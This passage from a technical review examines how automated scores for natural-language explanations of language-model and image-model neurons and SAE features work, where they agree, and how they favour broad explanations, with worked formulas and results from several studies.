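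Detection and fuzzing mostly agreed on activating passages with correct marks, but EleutherAI reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", in which the wrong tokens were marked. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer, Llama 3 70B. This was worrying because EleutherAI had chosen the wrong tokens at random, which should make them easy to reject. Another possibility is that the scorer judged each passage as a whole and accepted it because it fit the explanation.

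Balanced accuracy keeps such a failure from inflating the score, but the score still doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. For example, a scorer that accepts 90% of all markings, right or wrong, would have a plain accuracy of 67% on the 2024 set but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is chance level. The explanation could still be excellent. In the same experiments, fuzzing and detection scores were uncorrelated for explanations that the explainer wrote from randomly sampled examples.

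The failure was less complete in later work. Paulo and colleagues report a median balanced accuracy of 0.76 for fuzzing, and a scorer can reach that accuracy only if it rejects at least 52% of the negative examples.

Fuzzing scores differ in the negatives they use. Paulo and colleagues describe activating passages with the wrong tokens marked, as in 2024. Neuronpedia describes its version as 100 activating passages, ten from each of ten groups sorted by activation strength, and 100 non-activating passages with random tokens marked. That is an easier test, because the scorer can reject an unrelated passage by its topic without looking at the marks. The correct markings can also differ. According to Chen, the code behind Neuronpedia's scores marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage, so the scorer never has to judge the weakest ones.

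### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also tested two scores that don't require the scorer to answer questions.

Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation makes a passage easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of the passage $x$ twice, once after reading the explanation $z$ and once after reading a stock phrase $\tilde{z}$, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is

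$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

A good explanation should make this difference larger for activating passages than for non-activating ones. The surprisal score is the AUC when the difference is used to classify passages as activating or non-activating.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters converts the explanation and each passage into vectors. The method uses the similarity between the vectors as the confidence and again calculates an AUC. This is the fastest method, and a model with 7 billion parameters gave similar scores.

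These scores all test explanations of what text activates a feature. Intervention scoring, also proposed by Paulo and colleagues, instead tests explanations of how the feature changes the model's output.

### What the scores cost

With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at about $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs about $3,600 or $18,700, depending on the variant, which is roughly six or 32 times as much as detection. At the same rates, scoring the 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE would cost roughly $70,000 with detection and between $430,000 and $2.2 million with simulation.

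Detection and fuzzing cost less than simulation because their prompts and answers are shorter. In EleutherAI's 2024 measurements, judging five passages by detection or fuzzing took about 780 prompt tokens and 12 answer tokens, while simulating five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 answer tokens. EleutherAI listed the price of detection or fuzzing with GPT-4o mini as $125 per million features, but by its token counts, that price covers only five passages per feature. Scoring its full set of 70 passages would cost 14 times as much, or $1,750, which is still less than the $4,700 it listed for simulating five.

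### How well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations of Gemma features with all five methods, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for each. They compared the results by Spearman correlation, the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, which measures how similarly two methods order the explanations.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
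| **Detection** | 0.73 | | | |
| **Simulation** | 0.75 | 0.44 | | |
| **Embedding** | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | |
| **Surprisal** | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing scores, which both depend on individual tokens, agree well with each other. Detection, embedding and surprisal scores, which treat the passage as a whole, also agree well with one another. Agreement between the two groups is weaker, except between fuzzing and detection, and simulation and surprisal scores are nearly unrelated. The top tenth of explanations by simulation score would be a rather different set from the top tenth by detection score.

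Weak simulators cause some of the disagreement between the scores, but most of the disagreement between simulation and detection remained with a stronger simulator. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.75, and between simulation and detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38.

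The gap between human and model explanations also depends on the scoring method. One person's explanations of 100 features had median scores of 0.74 for detection and 0.75 for fuzzing, almost identical to those of Llama 70B's explanations. On simulation, the person's median was higher, at 0.36 compared with 0.29 for Llama 70B.

Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings of 81 explanations to find out which score best matches human judgment. The Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three scores clearly correlate with human judgment, but their ranking is less certain, because with 81 explanations the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.72.

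The raters judged how well an explanation described a feature's examples. They did not sort new passages, as the scorer does. Paulo and Belrose later acknowledged this difference in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). Comparing an explanation with activating text can show that it misses some of that text, but not how much other text it would also fit. For example, "American football" would look like a good description of fifty passages about tight ends. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the scores reward explanations that fit the activating text, but weak evidence that they penalize broad ones.

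Paulo and Belrose gave people a task closer to the scorer's, but without explanations. Each person saw five passages, four of which activated the same feature, and had to pick the odd one out. Over 56 features, human accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. This again favors fuzzing, but the task resembled fuzzing because the passages had marked tokens, with random marks on the odd one out. The task also measured how clear the features were, not how good their explanations were, and a clear feature can have a bad explanation.

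### When the scores disagree

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B has a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of 0.43. Its explanation is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and it describes the tone as often formal or descriptive. Paulo and colleagues report that most of the feature's activations are on phrases like "This is needed because", where the active tokens are "is needed", and "this is technically correct syntax", where the active token is "is".

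In fuzzing, brackets mark the words the scorer must judge. If they surround "is", the scorer only has to decide whether "is" links a subject to additional information, which it plainly does. The scorer can reject most randomly bracketed words because they are not linking verbs. Neither judgment requires it to identify which uses of "is" activate the feature.

In detection, the scorer has to find the pattern on its own, and the explanation is little help because many English sentences contain a linking verb. The scorer rejected the two passages quoted above. It accepted two that don't activate the feature, one saying that something "is better in the long run" and another in which a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". A score of 0.43 is slightly worse than guessing. A scorer could get it by accepting, for example, 35% of the activating passages and 49% of the others,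 since $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.35+0.51) = 0.43$.

The explanation correctly identifies the kind of token but is vague about the context. It scored high on fuzzing because the scorer could judge the marked tokens without using the context.

An explanation can also get a high fuzzing score without specifying exactly which tokens activate the feature. Another feature in the same layer has the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" and a fuzzing score of 0.97, but its simulation score is only 0.19. In fuzzing, the marks are either on part of a link or on something else, and the scorer can easily tell which. Simulation also works with tokens, but the simulator has to predict which parts of the link are active, and the explanation doesn't specify them.

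Scoring whole passages can reward an explanation that is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on the closing bracket of a citation, and its explanation is "academic writing". Detection could give this a high score, because the activating passages are all academic and most random passages are not. Fuzzing would expose the problem if its negatives were activating passages with the wrong tokens marked, because "academic writing" fits the right and wrong tokens equally well. Neuronpedia's version of fuzzing might not, because most of its negatives are not academic.

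Paulo and colleagues found a case of this with embedding scores. The explanation for one layer 16 feature describes verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement or progression. It has an embedding score of 0.74, because most of the activating passages mention motion, but a simulation score of 0.04. In one passage, the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and on the wrong "to", and missed the actual activation in "to close down".

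Embedding scores can also be too low. A feature in layer 24 is active on words such as "plus", and its explanation describes logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in sentences about installation costs and potato bread, which gave the explanation a simulation score of 0.73. Its embedding score was 0.43, because a sentence about potato bread has little in common with a description of conjunctions.

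## Why a broad explanation can outscore an accurate one

The "don't stop" neuron, which Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering, is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" is far too broad, because it also fits "bus stop" and "stop sign", but it still gets a high simulation score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues use this example in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) to argue that the score "disproportionately depends on recall".

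The broad explanation scores well because of the passages used to score it. With top-and-random sampling, half of the passages strongly activate the neuron, so they contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", and the simulator correctly predicts activity on "stop". The other half are random passages, few of which contain "stop", so the simulator correctly predicts no activity. A passage about a bus stop would show that the explanation is wrong, but neither half is likely to include one.

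EleutherAI uses the same example, with "won't" in place of "can't", and adds that "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow. It also applies the criticism of simulation to its own detection and fuzzing scores, because their random counterexamples provide only "a weak signal for precision". Paulo and colleagues are more optimistic, and write that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes non-activating passages.

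### What breadth costs

The calculation below is an idealized illustration, not a published result. It assumes that each passage either activates the feature or doesn't, that the scorer applies every explanation without error, and that the non-activating passages are a random sample of the text on which the feature is inactive. It also ignores chance variation between samples.

Let $p$ be the share of all passages that activate the feature. A broad explanation covers a larger share, $b$, which includes all the activating passages. Its recall is therefore 1 and its precision is $p/b$. The false positive rate, $F$, is the share of non-activating passages that the scorer wrongly accepts:

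$$F = \frac{b-p}{1-p}$$

The scorer's accuracy is 1 on the activating passages and $1-F$ on the others, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{b-p}{2(1-p)}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues derive an equivalent formula. If the scorer answers only yes or no, this is also the AUC.

The correlation depends on the mix of passages as well. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the scoring passages activate the feature, and the scorer accepts a share $R$ of those and a share $F$ of the rest. Then

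$$r = (R-F)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

where $q$ is the share of all scoring passages that the scorer accepts. Setting $\pi = p$ gives the correlation under uniform sampling, in which every passage is equally likely to appear. Setting $\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives the correlation when half of the passages activate the feature.

Suppose, using invented frequencies, that one passage in 1,000 contains "don't stop" or "can't stop" ($p = 0.001$), with the two phrases equally common, and that one in 100 contains "stop" ($b = 0.01$). The broad explanation then has a false positive rate of only 0.9%. The narrow explanation covers half of the activating passages and has no false positives.

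| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, half activating | Correlation, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad: "stop" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Nine out of ten passages that match the broad explanation don't activate the feature. The broad explanation still scores far higher than the narrow one on balanced accuracy, and on correlation when half of the passages are activating. The narrow explanation scores higher on F1 and the uniform correlation.

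The broad explanation would have higher balanced accuracy than the narrow one as long as it covered less than half of all text, which is about 500 times the amount that activates the feature. It would have a higher F1 score only if it covered less than twice the amount of text that activates the feature.

The accurate explanation still gets the highest score on every measure, but its lead over the broad one in balanced accuracy is less than half a percentage point. If the scorer misses just one of 100 activating passages when using the accurate explanation, balanced accuracy falls to 0.995, slightly below the broad explanation's 0.9955. The scorer probably makes such mistakes more often with exact explanations, since it has more to check with "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" than with "the word 'stop'".

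The broad explanation and the accurate one also get identical scores if none of the random passages contains "stop", which is more likely when the test set is small. At the frequencies above, the probability is about 91% with the 10 random passages SAEBench uses, 83% with the 20 in EleutherAI's 2024 set, and 40% with the 100 that Paulo and colleagues use.

### Sparser features

Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific, and the same formulas show why. The table below varies only the rarity of the feature. The broad explanation always covers ten times as much text as the feature activates on, so its precision stays at 0.10 and its F1 at 0.18.

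| Passages that activate the feature | Passages the explanation covers | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, half activating | Correlation, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.32 |

For a feature that is active on 5% of passages, balanced accuracy penalizes the explanation heavily. The penalty is almost zero in the last row, where the feature is rarer, and Paulo and colleagues estimate that typical dictionary features are even rarer than that.

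When $p$ is very small, balanced accuracy is close to $1 - b/2$. The score falls below 1 by about half the share of all text that the explanation covers, however little of that text activates the feature. If a larger SAE had a feature for only one use of "stop", active on one passage in 10,000, the label "stop" would have a precision of 1% and still get a balanced accuracy of 0.995.

This is why the claim that detection measures precision needs qualifying. Detection estimates $R$ and $F$, but precision also depends on $p$:

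$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

In a test set where half of the passages activate the feature, 99% of the passages containing "stop" activate it, compared with 10% in ordinary text. The explanation looks precise on the test set because activating passages are 500 times as common there.

Measuring precision directly would require running the scorer on a great deal of ordinary text, which Gao and colleagues describe as "extremely expensive" when the scorer is GPT-4. They instead used explanations from a method called Neuron to Graph, which finds the shortest ending of an activating passage that still activates the feature at half strength or more, then replaces the tokens that don't matter with wildcards. A program can match these patterns against any amount of text, so measuring their precision takes little compute. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall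 of 0.56. But such patterns can express far less than an English sentence, and Gao and colleagues left measuring the precision of English explanations to future work.

### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the same problem appears with real neurons. They start from the correct concept for a neuron, written as a list of labels: 1 for each input that contains the concept and 0 for each that does not. Then they damage the list in one of two ways:

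- The Extra Labels Test changes randomly chosen zeros to ones until there are about twice as many ones as before. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, with a precision of about half its original value.
- The Missing Labels Test changes each one to a zero with a probability of 50%. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow.

A good measure should give the damaged labels a lower score in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues put all the measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and count a drop only if it exceeds 0.001. To pass, a measure's score must drop for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The measure must also pass a simulated version of the tests with ideal neurons, which match their concepts perfectly and are active on anything from 0.01% to about half of the inputs.

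The real neurons came from eight settings. Six used image models, with concepts such as object categories, types of place and bird markings. The other two used the final layers of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, where each unit predicts a particular token, so its correct explanation is known. For top-and-random sampling, the test set had 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the neuron most strongly and 25 random ones.

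The table gives the share of neurons for which each score dropped, averaged over the eight settings. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known concepts, in which 1 is a perfect result.

| Measure | Extra Labels | Missing Labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 99.8% | 45.7% | 0.80 |
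| Correlation, top-and-random | 60.3% | 87.8% | 0.66 |
| AUC | 59.2% | 95.0% | 0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0% | 98.7% | 0.67 |

Only the first two measures in the table pass. Precision fails because it doesn't penalize narrow explanations. The four measures below it, which include the formulas behind most simulation and detection scores, fail the Extra Labels Test. Recall never drops in that test, because adding labels cannot make an explanation cover less of the neuron's activity.

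Rarity has a strong effect that the averages don't show, consistent with the calculation above. Balanced accuracy dropped for every neuron tested on the bird concepts, each of which was present in at least 5% of the pictures, but for fewer than 10% of neurons in the two GPT-2 models. In those models, top-and-random correlation dropped for 48% and 51% of neurons, roughly what random fluctuation would produce, while correlation on the full text dropped for every neuron.

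Balanced accuracy and top-and-random correlation fail for somewhat different reasons. In a further check on one image model, Oikarinen and colleagues counted any drop in score above 0.0001, a threshold ten times smaller than before. The share of neurons for which balanced accuracy dropped rose from 23% to almost 100%. Balanced accuracy therefore scores the accurate labels higher, but the difference is too small to matter in a test with a few dozen passages and an imperfect scorer. For top-and-random correlation, the share barely changed and stayed below 50%. With only 25 random inputs, the sample usually contains none of the extra labels for a rare concept, so the score does not fall.

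Real explanations may not be broad in a random way. Someone who mislabels a beagle neuron is likely to write "dog", not "beagles and some unrelated pictures". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels Test on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, replacing each category with the next broader one in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same measures passed as before, and the same ones failed. They call the results "essentially identical", which is too strong for balanced accuracy. It dropped for 65% of neurons with the real broader categories and for none with random labels, probably because the broader category is often much more than twice the size of the original. An ImageNet category makes up about 0.1% of the pictures, so by the formula above, an explanation has to cover more than three times as many pictures as it should before balanced accuracy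 falls by 0.001.

### Choosing between explanations

The test with damaged labels shows whether a measure is sensitive to breadth, but not whether a researcher using it would choose the wrong explanation. The test on neurons with known concepts comes closer to showing that. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarized each ranking as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and close to 0 if the order is random.

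Uniform correlation had the highest average score over ten setups, at 0.88. Top-and-random correlation averaged 0.66, slightly less than recall alone. Rank correlation on a top-and-random sample, which Oikarinen and colleagues list as Anthropic's method for dictionary features, averaged 0.34.

Two of the setups, which used the same ImageNet classifier, show the effect of making broader explanations available. In the first, the candidate explanations were 1,000 categories, none of which contains another. In the second, Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories and neurons to represent them.

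| Measure | 1,000 separate categories | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

When the categories don't overlap, any of these measures works well enough. When the candidates include both a broad category and a narrower one within it, such as "dog" and "beagle", recall is nearly useless and top-and-random correlation is wrong much of the time. Balanced accuracy also did well on the two GPT-2 models, at 0.98 and 1.00, but there every candidate was a single token and none was a broader version of another. An explainer that writes in English can make almost any description broader by removing a condition.

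Oikarinen and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this second test. It mostly uses neurons in the final layer, because their functions are known, and neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently. They are more confident in the label tests, because measures fail those for a mathematical reason, the rarity of the concept, which applies to any neuron or feature. But passing the label tests doesn't prove that a measure is good. The tests also use true labels, so they don't measure how a language model would misread an explanation.

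### Biased samples and biased measures

A more representative sample would correct Pearson correlation and F1, but balanced accuracy needs a different remedy. Pearson correlation is a sound measure, but top-and-random sampling distorts it. The broad explanation for the "stop" feature gets a correlation of 0.99 on the skewed sample and 0.31 on ordinary text. Its F1 also rises, from 0.18 to 0.996, when half of the passages are activating. Its balanced accuracy is 0.995 on either sample because the formula always gives activating and non-activating passages equal weight.

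Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that using so many strongly activating passages "introduces bias", which researchers accept to keep simulation affordable. In principle, they could keep the skewed sample and remove the bias by weighting each passage by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability in the actual sample. If half of the sampled passages are activating but only one in 1,000 would be under uniform sampling, each non-activating passage counts 999 times as much as an activating one.

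Weighting alone doesn't help much with a small sample, though. Suppose the test set has 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages. If one of the random passages contains "stop", the weighted precision of the broad explanation is $100/(100+999)$, or 0.09, close to the true value of 0.10. If two do, it is 0.05, and if none does, which happens 40% of the time, it is 1. A reliable estimate requires many more passages or a better way of choosing them.

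In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) choose the inputs more carefully. They study neurons in image models and pay people to judge which pictures fit an explanation. Having three people judge every picture in the dataset would cost about $600 per explanation, so people judge only a sample. A cheap image model first guesses which pictures fit, and the sampling favors pictures on which the neuron is strongly active and the explanation probably fits. Pictures that seem to fit but don't activate the neuron are also more likely to be chosen than ordinary ones, so the sample includes likely false positives. After weighting, this method estimated the full-dataset correlation about as accurately as uniform sampling did with 30 times as many pictures.

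The full-dataset correlation is very sensitive to mistakes by whoever applies the explanation. The paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time. When a concept is rare, even a much lower error rate produces more false positives than there are true examples. If a language model did the scoring and wrongly accepted 0.9% of random passages, the accurate explanation of the "stop" feature would get a uniform correlation of 0.31, the same as the broad one. A low score on representative text can therefore result from either a broad explanation or a scorer that makes occasional mistakes. On a half-and-half sample, the same error rate would barely lower the accurate explanation's score, which is an advantage of that design.

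Another option is to keep yes-or-no scoring but replace some of the random passages with close negatives. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) does this to address explanations that "tend to be overly broad".

### Which broad explanations lose points

Random negatives lower the score of an explanation that covers a large part of all text. For a rare feature, an explanation that fits 40% of passages gets a balanced accuracy of about 0.80, and one that fits every passage gets 0.50, which is chance level. The explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which has a detection score of 0.43, is broad in this sense. The explanations that avoid this penalty are many times broader than the feature but still rare in ordinary text, such as "stop", "legal documents" or "chess".

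In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 different labels in a public set of 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in two models. These features are not all alike, since the researchers' notes describe some as active in "algebra contexts" and others in "scientific contexts". A detection score compares an explanation with one feature at a time, so it doesn't fall when the explanation fits a hundred other features equally well. McCann concludes that an explainer optimized for high scores will tend to produce generic explanations that are true of the whole group.

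McCann argued for this tendency but did not measure it or generate any new explanations or scores. "Plural nouns" is a weak example because most passages contain a plural noun. A scorer given this label would accept nearly every random passage, so its detection score would be close to chance. The argument is more convincing for labels that describe something rare in ordinary text but fit several features. For example, "stop" would fit all three if an SAE had separate features for "don't stop", "bus stop" and "stop sign".

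Scoring individual tokens adds a second penalty, for false positives inside the activating passages. Suppose a simulator scores five activating and five random passages of 64 tokens each, and the feature is active on one token in each activating passage. An explanation that fits only those tokens gets a correlation of 1. If it also fits one wrong token in each activating passage, the correlation falls to 0.70. If it gives only the topic of the activating passages, so that the simulator predicts equal activity on all their tokens, the correlation is 0.09, although detection would give the same explanation a perfect score.

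Chen provides a general formula for this effect, which splits the correlation into a part between passages and a part within them. In simplified notation, it is

$$r = r_b\sqrt{v\hat v} + r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}$$

Here $v$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between passages, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. The within-passage correlation, $r_w$, measures whether the simulator picks the right tokens in each passage, and $r_b$ measures whether it predicts the right average level for each passage. If an explanation gives only the topic, the predictions don't vary within a passage, so the within-passage term is zero and the score cannot exceed $\sqrt{v}$. For a feature that is active on one token in 64, $v$ is very low, so such an explanation scores poorly. For a neuron that is active on most of the tokens in a passage, $v$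 can be high, so such an explanation can score higher.

However, token-level scoring doesn't detect the error in the broad explanation of the "don't stop" neuron. A passage that contains "don't stop" seldom contains another "stop" on which the neuron is inactive, so the simulator has few chances to make a mistake. Fuzzing also misses the error, because its randomly placed wrong marks almost never fall on "stop". A scorer can therefore reject them as easily with the broad explanation as with the accurate one.

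## Whether high-scoring explanations hold up under independent tests

The "stop" example shows that a broad explanation can get a high score, but not how often high-scoring explanations are wrong. Measuring that requires testing explanations on text chosen for the purpose, which Jing Huang and colleagues did for OpenAI's neuron explanations later in 2023, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Since then, one group has paid people to check explanations of image neurons, and two others have measured how the scores change when part of the system is random.

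### An audit of OpenAI's best explanations

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons, or 0.6% of the total, whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. OpenAI had reported just over 1,000. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the neurons they counted.

An explanation such as "days of the week" doesn't say exactly when the neuron should be active, so they turned each one into an "all and only" claim: the neuron is active on all text that fits the explanation, and only on that text. If $S_E$ is the set of strings that fit explanation $E$, and $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on string $q$, the claim is

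$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E \quad \text{for every test string } q$$

The set $S_E$ is infinite. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", it includes "2001" and also phrases such as "the year before 2002". The audit therefore used a limited number of strings, in two groups of sentences for each neuron.

The first group tested precision. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. Those that didn't activate the neuron counted as false positives. The second group tested recall. The researchers searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation. Strings that didn't fit counted as false negatives. For explanations about spelling, the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with a program, because a language model doesn't receive text as individual letters. They also checked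 the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

The explanations, which were supposed to be the best in the release, had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero, so GPT-4's explanations do contain real information about their neurons. But more than a third of the strings that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation.

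Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores were not better as measured by F1. The correlation between the two was −0.1 across 300 neurons, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.01. This is limited evidence against the simulation score because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with F1. The audit did not include low-scoring explanations, so it doesn't show whether an explanation that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.3.

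According to Huang and colleagues, the explanations scored high despite their low precision because OpenAI's five random excerpts per neuron seldom include text that the explanation wrongly covers, the same weakness as in the "stop" example.

### Why recall was lower than precision

The audit found that explanations were too broad in some ways and too narrow in others, often within the same explanation. Precision was not the lower figure, which suggests that excess breadth was not the main problem. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery", and the label's false positives were on days that did not follow the word "on". The neuron was also consistently active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The label omits the preposition, which makes it too broad, and the websites, which makes it too narrow.

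Polysemanticity also lowers recall. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations with false negatives and found at least six in which the neuron was active on the opposite of the stated concept. One neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on words such as "drastic" and "enormous" as on "negligible" and "tiny". Most of the other false negatives were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own.

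The activation threshold also matters. The audit counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's method gave weak activations little weight. A higher threshold might have raised recall, but it could not have raised precision above the audit's 0.64, because the same number of strings would fit the explanation and no more of them would count as active.

Both figures also depend on the choice of test strings. The precision test gives each of the 20 listed words equal weight, although some are far more common than others in ordinary text. The neuron labeled "color-related words" was inactive on "magenta", and that error counts as much as an error on "blue" would. If neurons tend to be active on common examples of a concept and inactive on rare ones, precision on ordinary text would be higher than 0.64. Recall depends on how many active strings that don't fit the explanation the researchers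 include. If a test has equal numbers of active strings that fit and active strings that don't, recall is 0.50. Doubling the second group would lower recall to 0.33 without any change in the neuron or the explanation. The gap between 0.64 and 0.50 is therefore not a reliable measure of whether narrowness is a bigger problem than breadth.

The audit probably understates vagueness, because the researchers removed ambiguous sentences before computing the results. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Other explanations name a general concept and then a specific one, a common pattern, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It's unclear whether this predicts any activity on a question mark. Explanations about the form of words, such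 as their spelling, are less ambiguous and had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

### Swapping activations between inputs

The sentences test whether a neuron is active when it should be according to the explanation. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the neuron to represent the concept. In this test, called an interchange intervention, they recorded a neuron's activation while GPT-2 XL processed one input, then inserted that value while the model processed another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

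They mostly applied this test to groups of neurons, since a network usually spreads a concept over many. The six concepts they chose, including numbers, verbs and locations, cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly, such as converting miles to kilometers or naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept. They then swapped activations between paired inputs, first for the top 1% of neurons, then the top 6%, and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted across 256 pairs.

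On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had no more effect than randomly chosen neurons. Neurons with number-related explanations had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen simply for being most active on words for the concept and least active on the other words in the test. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer.

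OpenAI never claimed that its explanations described a neuron's effects, and had warned that its score did not measure them. Still, the explanations left out most of the information that the activations contained about which neurons mattered. The simple alternative succeeded using only activations, which counts against the idea that the explanations failed only because what activates a neuron is a poor guide to what it does. The alternative did have the advantage of using activations on the test inputs themselves, whereas GPT-4 had seen five excerpts per neuron.

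### Human ratings beyond the top activations

People can also check explanations. In most studies, raters see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge how well a description fits them. Like the human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected, these judgments measure only recall, because raters never see inputs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive. They also don't see inputs that activate the neuron more weakly.

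*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses raters to estimate the correlation between explanation and activation over a whole collection of 50,000 pictures. It is the final version of the crowdsourcing study described in the previous section, and some of its figures are less favorable. The sampling method reduces the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13, compared with 30 in the earlier version. It now spreads a fifth of the sampling weight evenly over the collection, so that pictures misjudged by SigLIP, the model that guides the sampling, can still be selected.

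The estimated error rate of the raters also rose, from 13% to 23%. Because most concepts are rare, a "yes" from a rater is often a mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues handle this with Bayes' rule. If $k$ of $m$ raters say that the concept is present, each rater is wrong with probability $\eta$, and the concept has a prior probability $\beta$ of being in the picture, then the probability that it is really there is

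$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With $\eta = 0.23$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the probability that the concept is present is only 15% after two "yes" answers out of three, and 66% after three. Under a majority vote, the concept would count as certainly present in both cases. The preferred version takes $\beta$ from SigLIP's estimate for each picture. If that estimate is 50%, two "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to 77%.

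The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, with one explanation per neuron from each of five methods. Three people rated each of 180 pictures per explanation, for a total cost of $2,160. Linear Explanations, which normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, could use only one concept here. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose from a list of concepts. The other two methods use language models to write descriptions. Describe-and-Dissect works from the top-activating pictures, while MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit pictures to test its ideas. The table gives each method's average correlation, first with SigLIP's estimates as the prior and then with the same prior for every picture.

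| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
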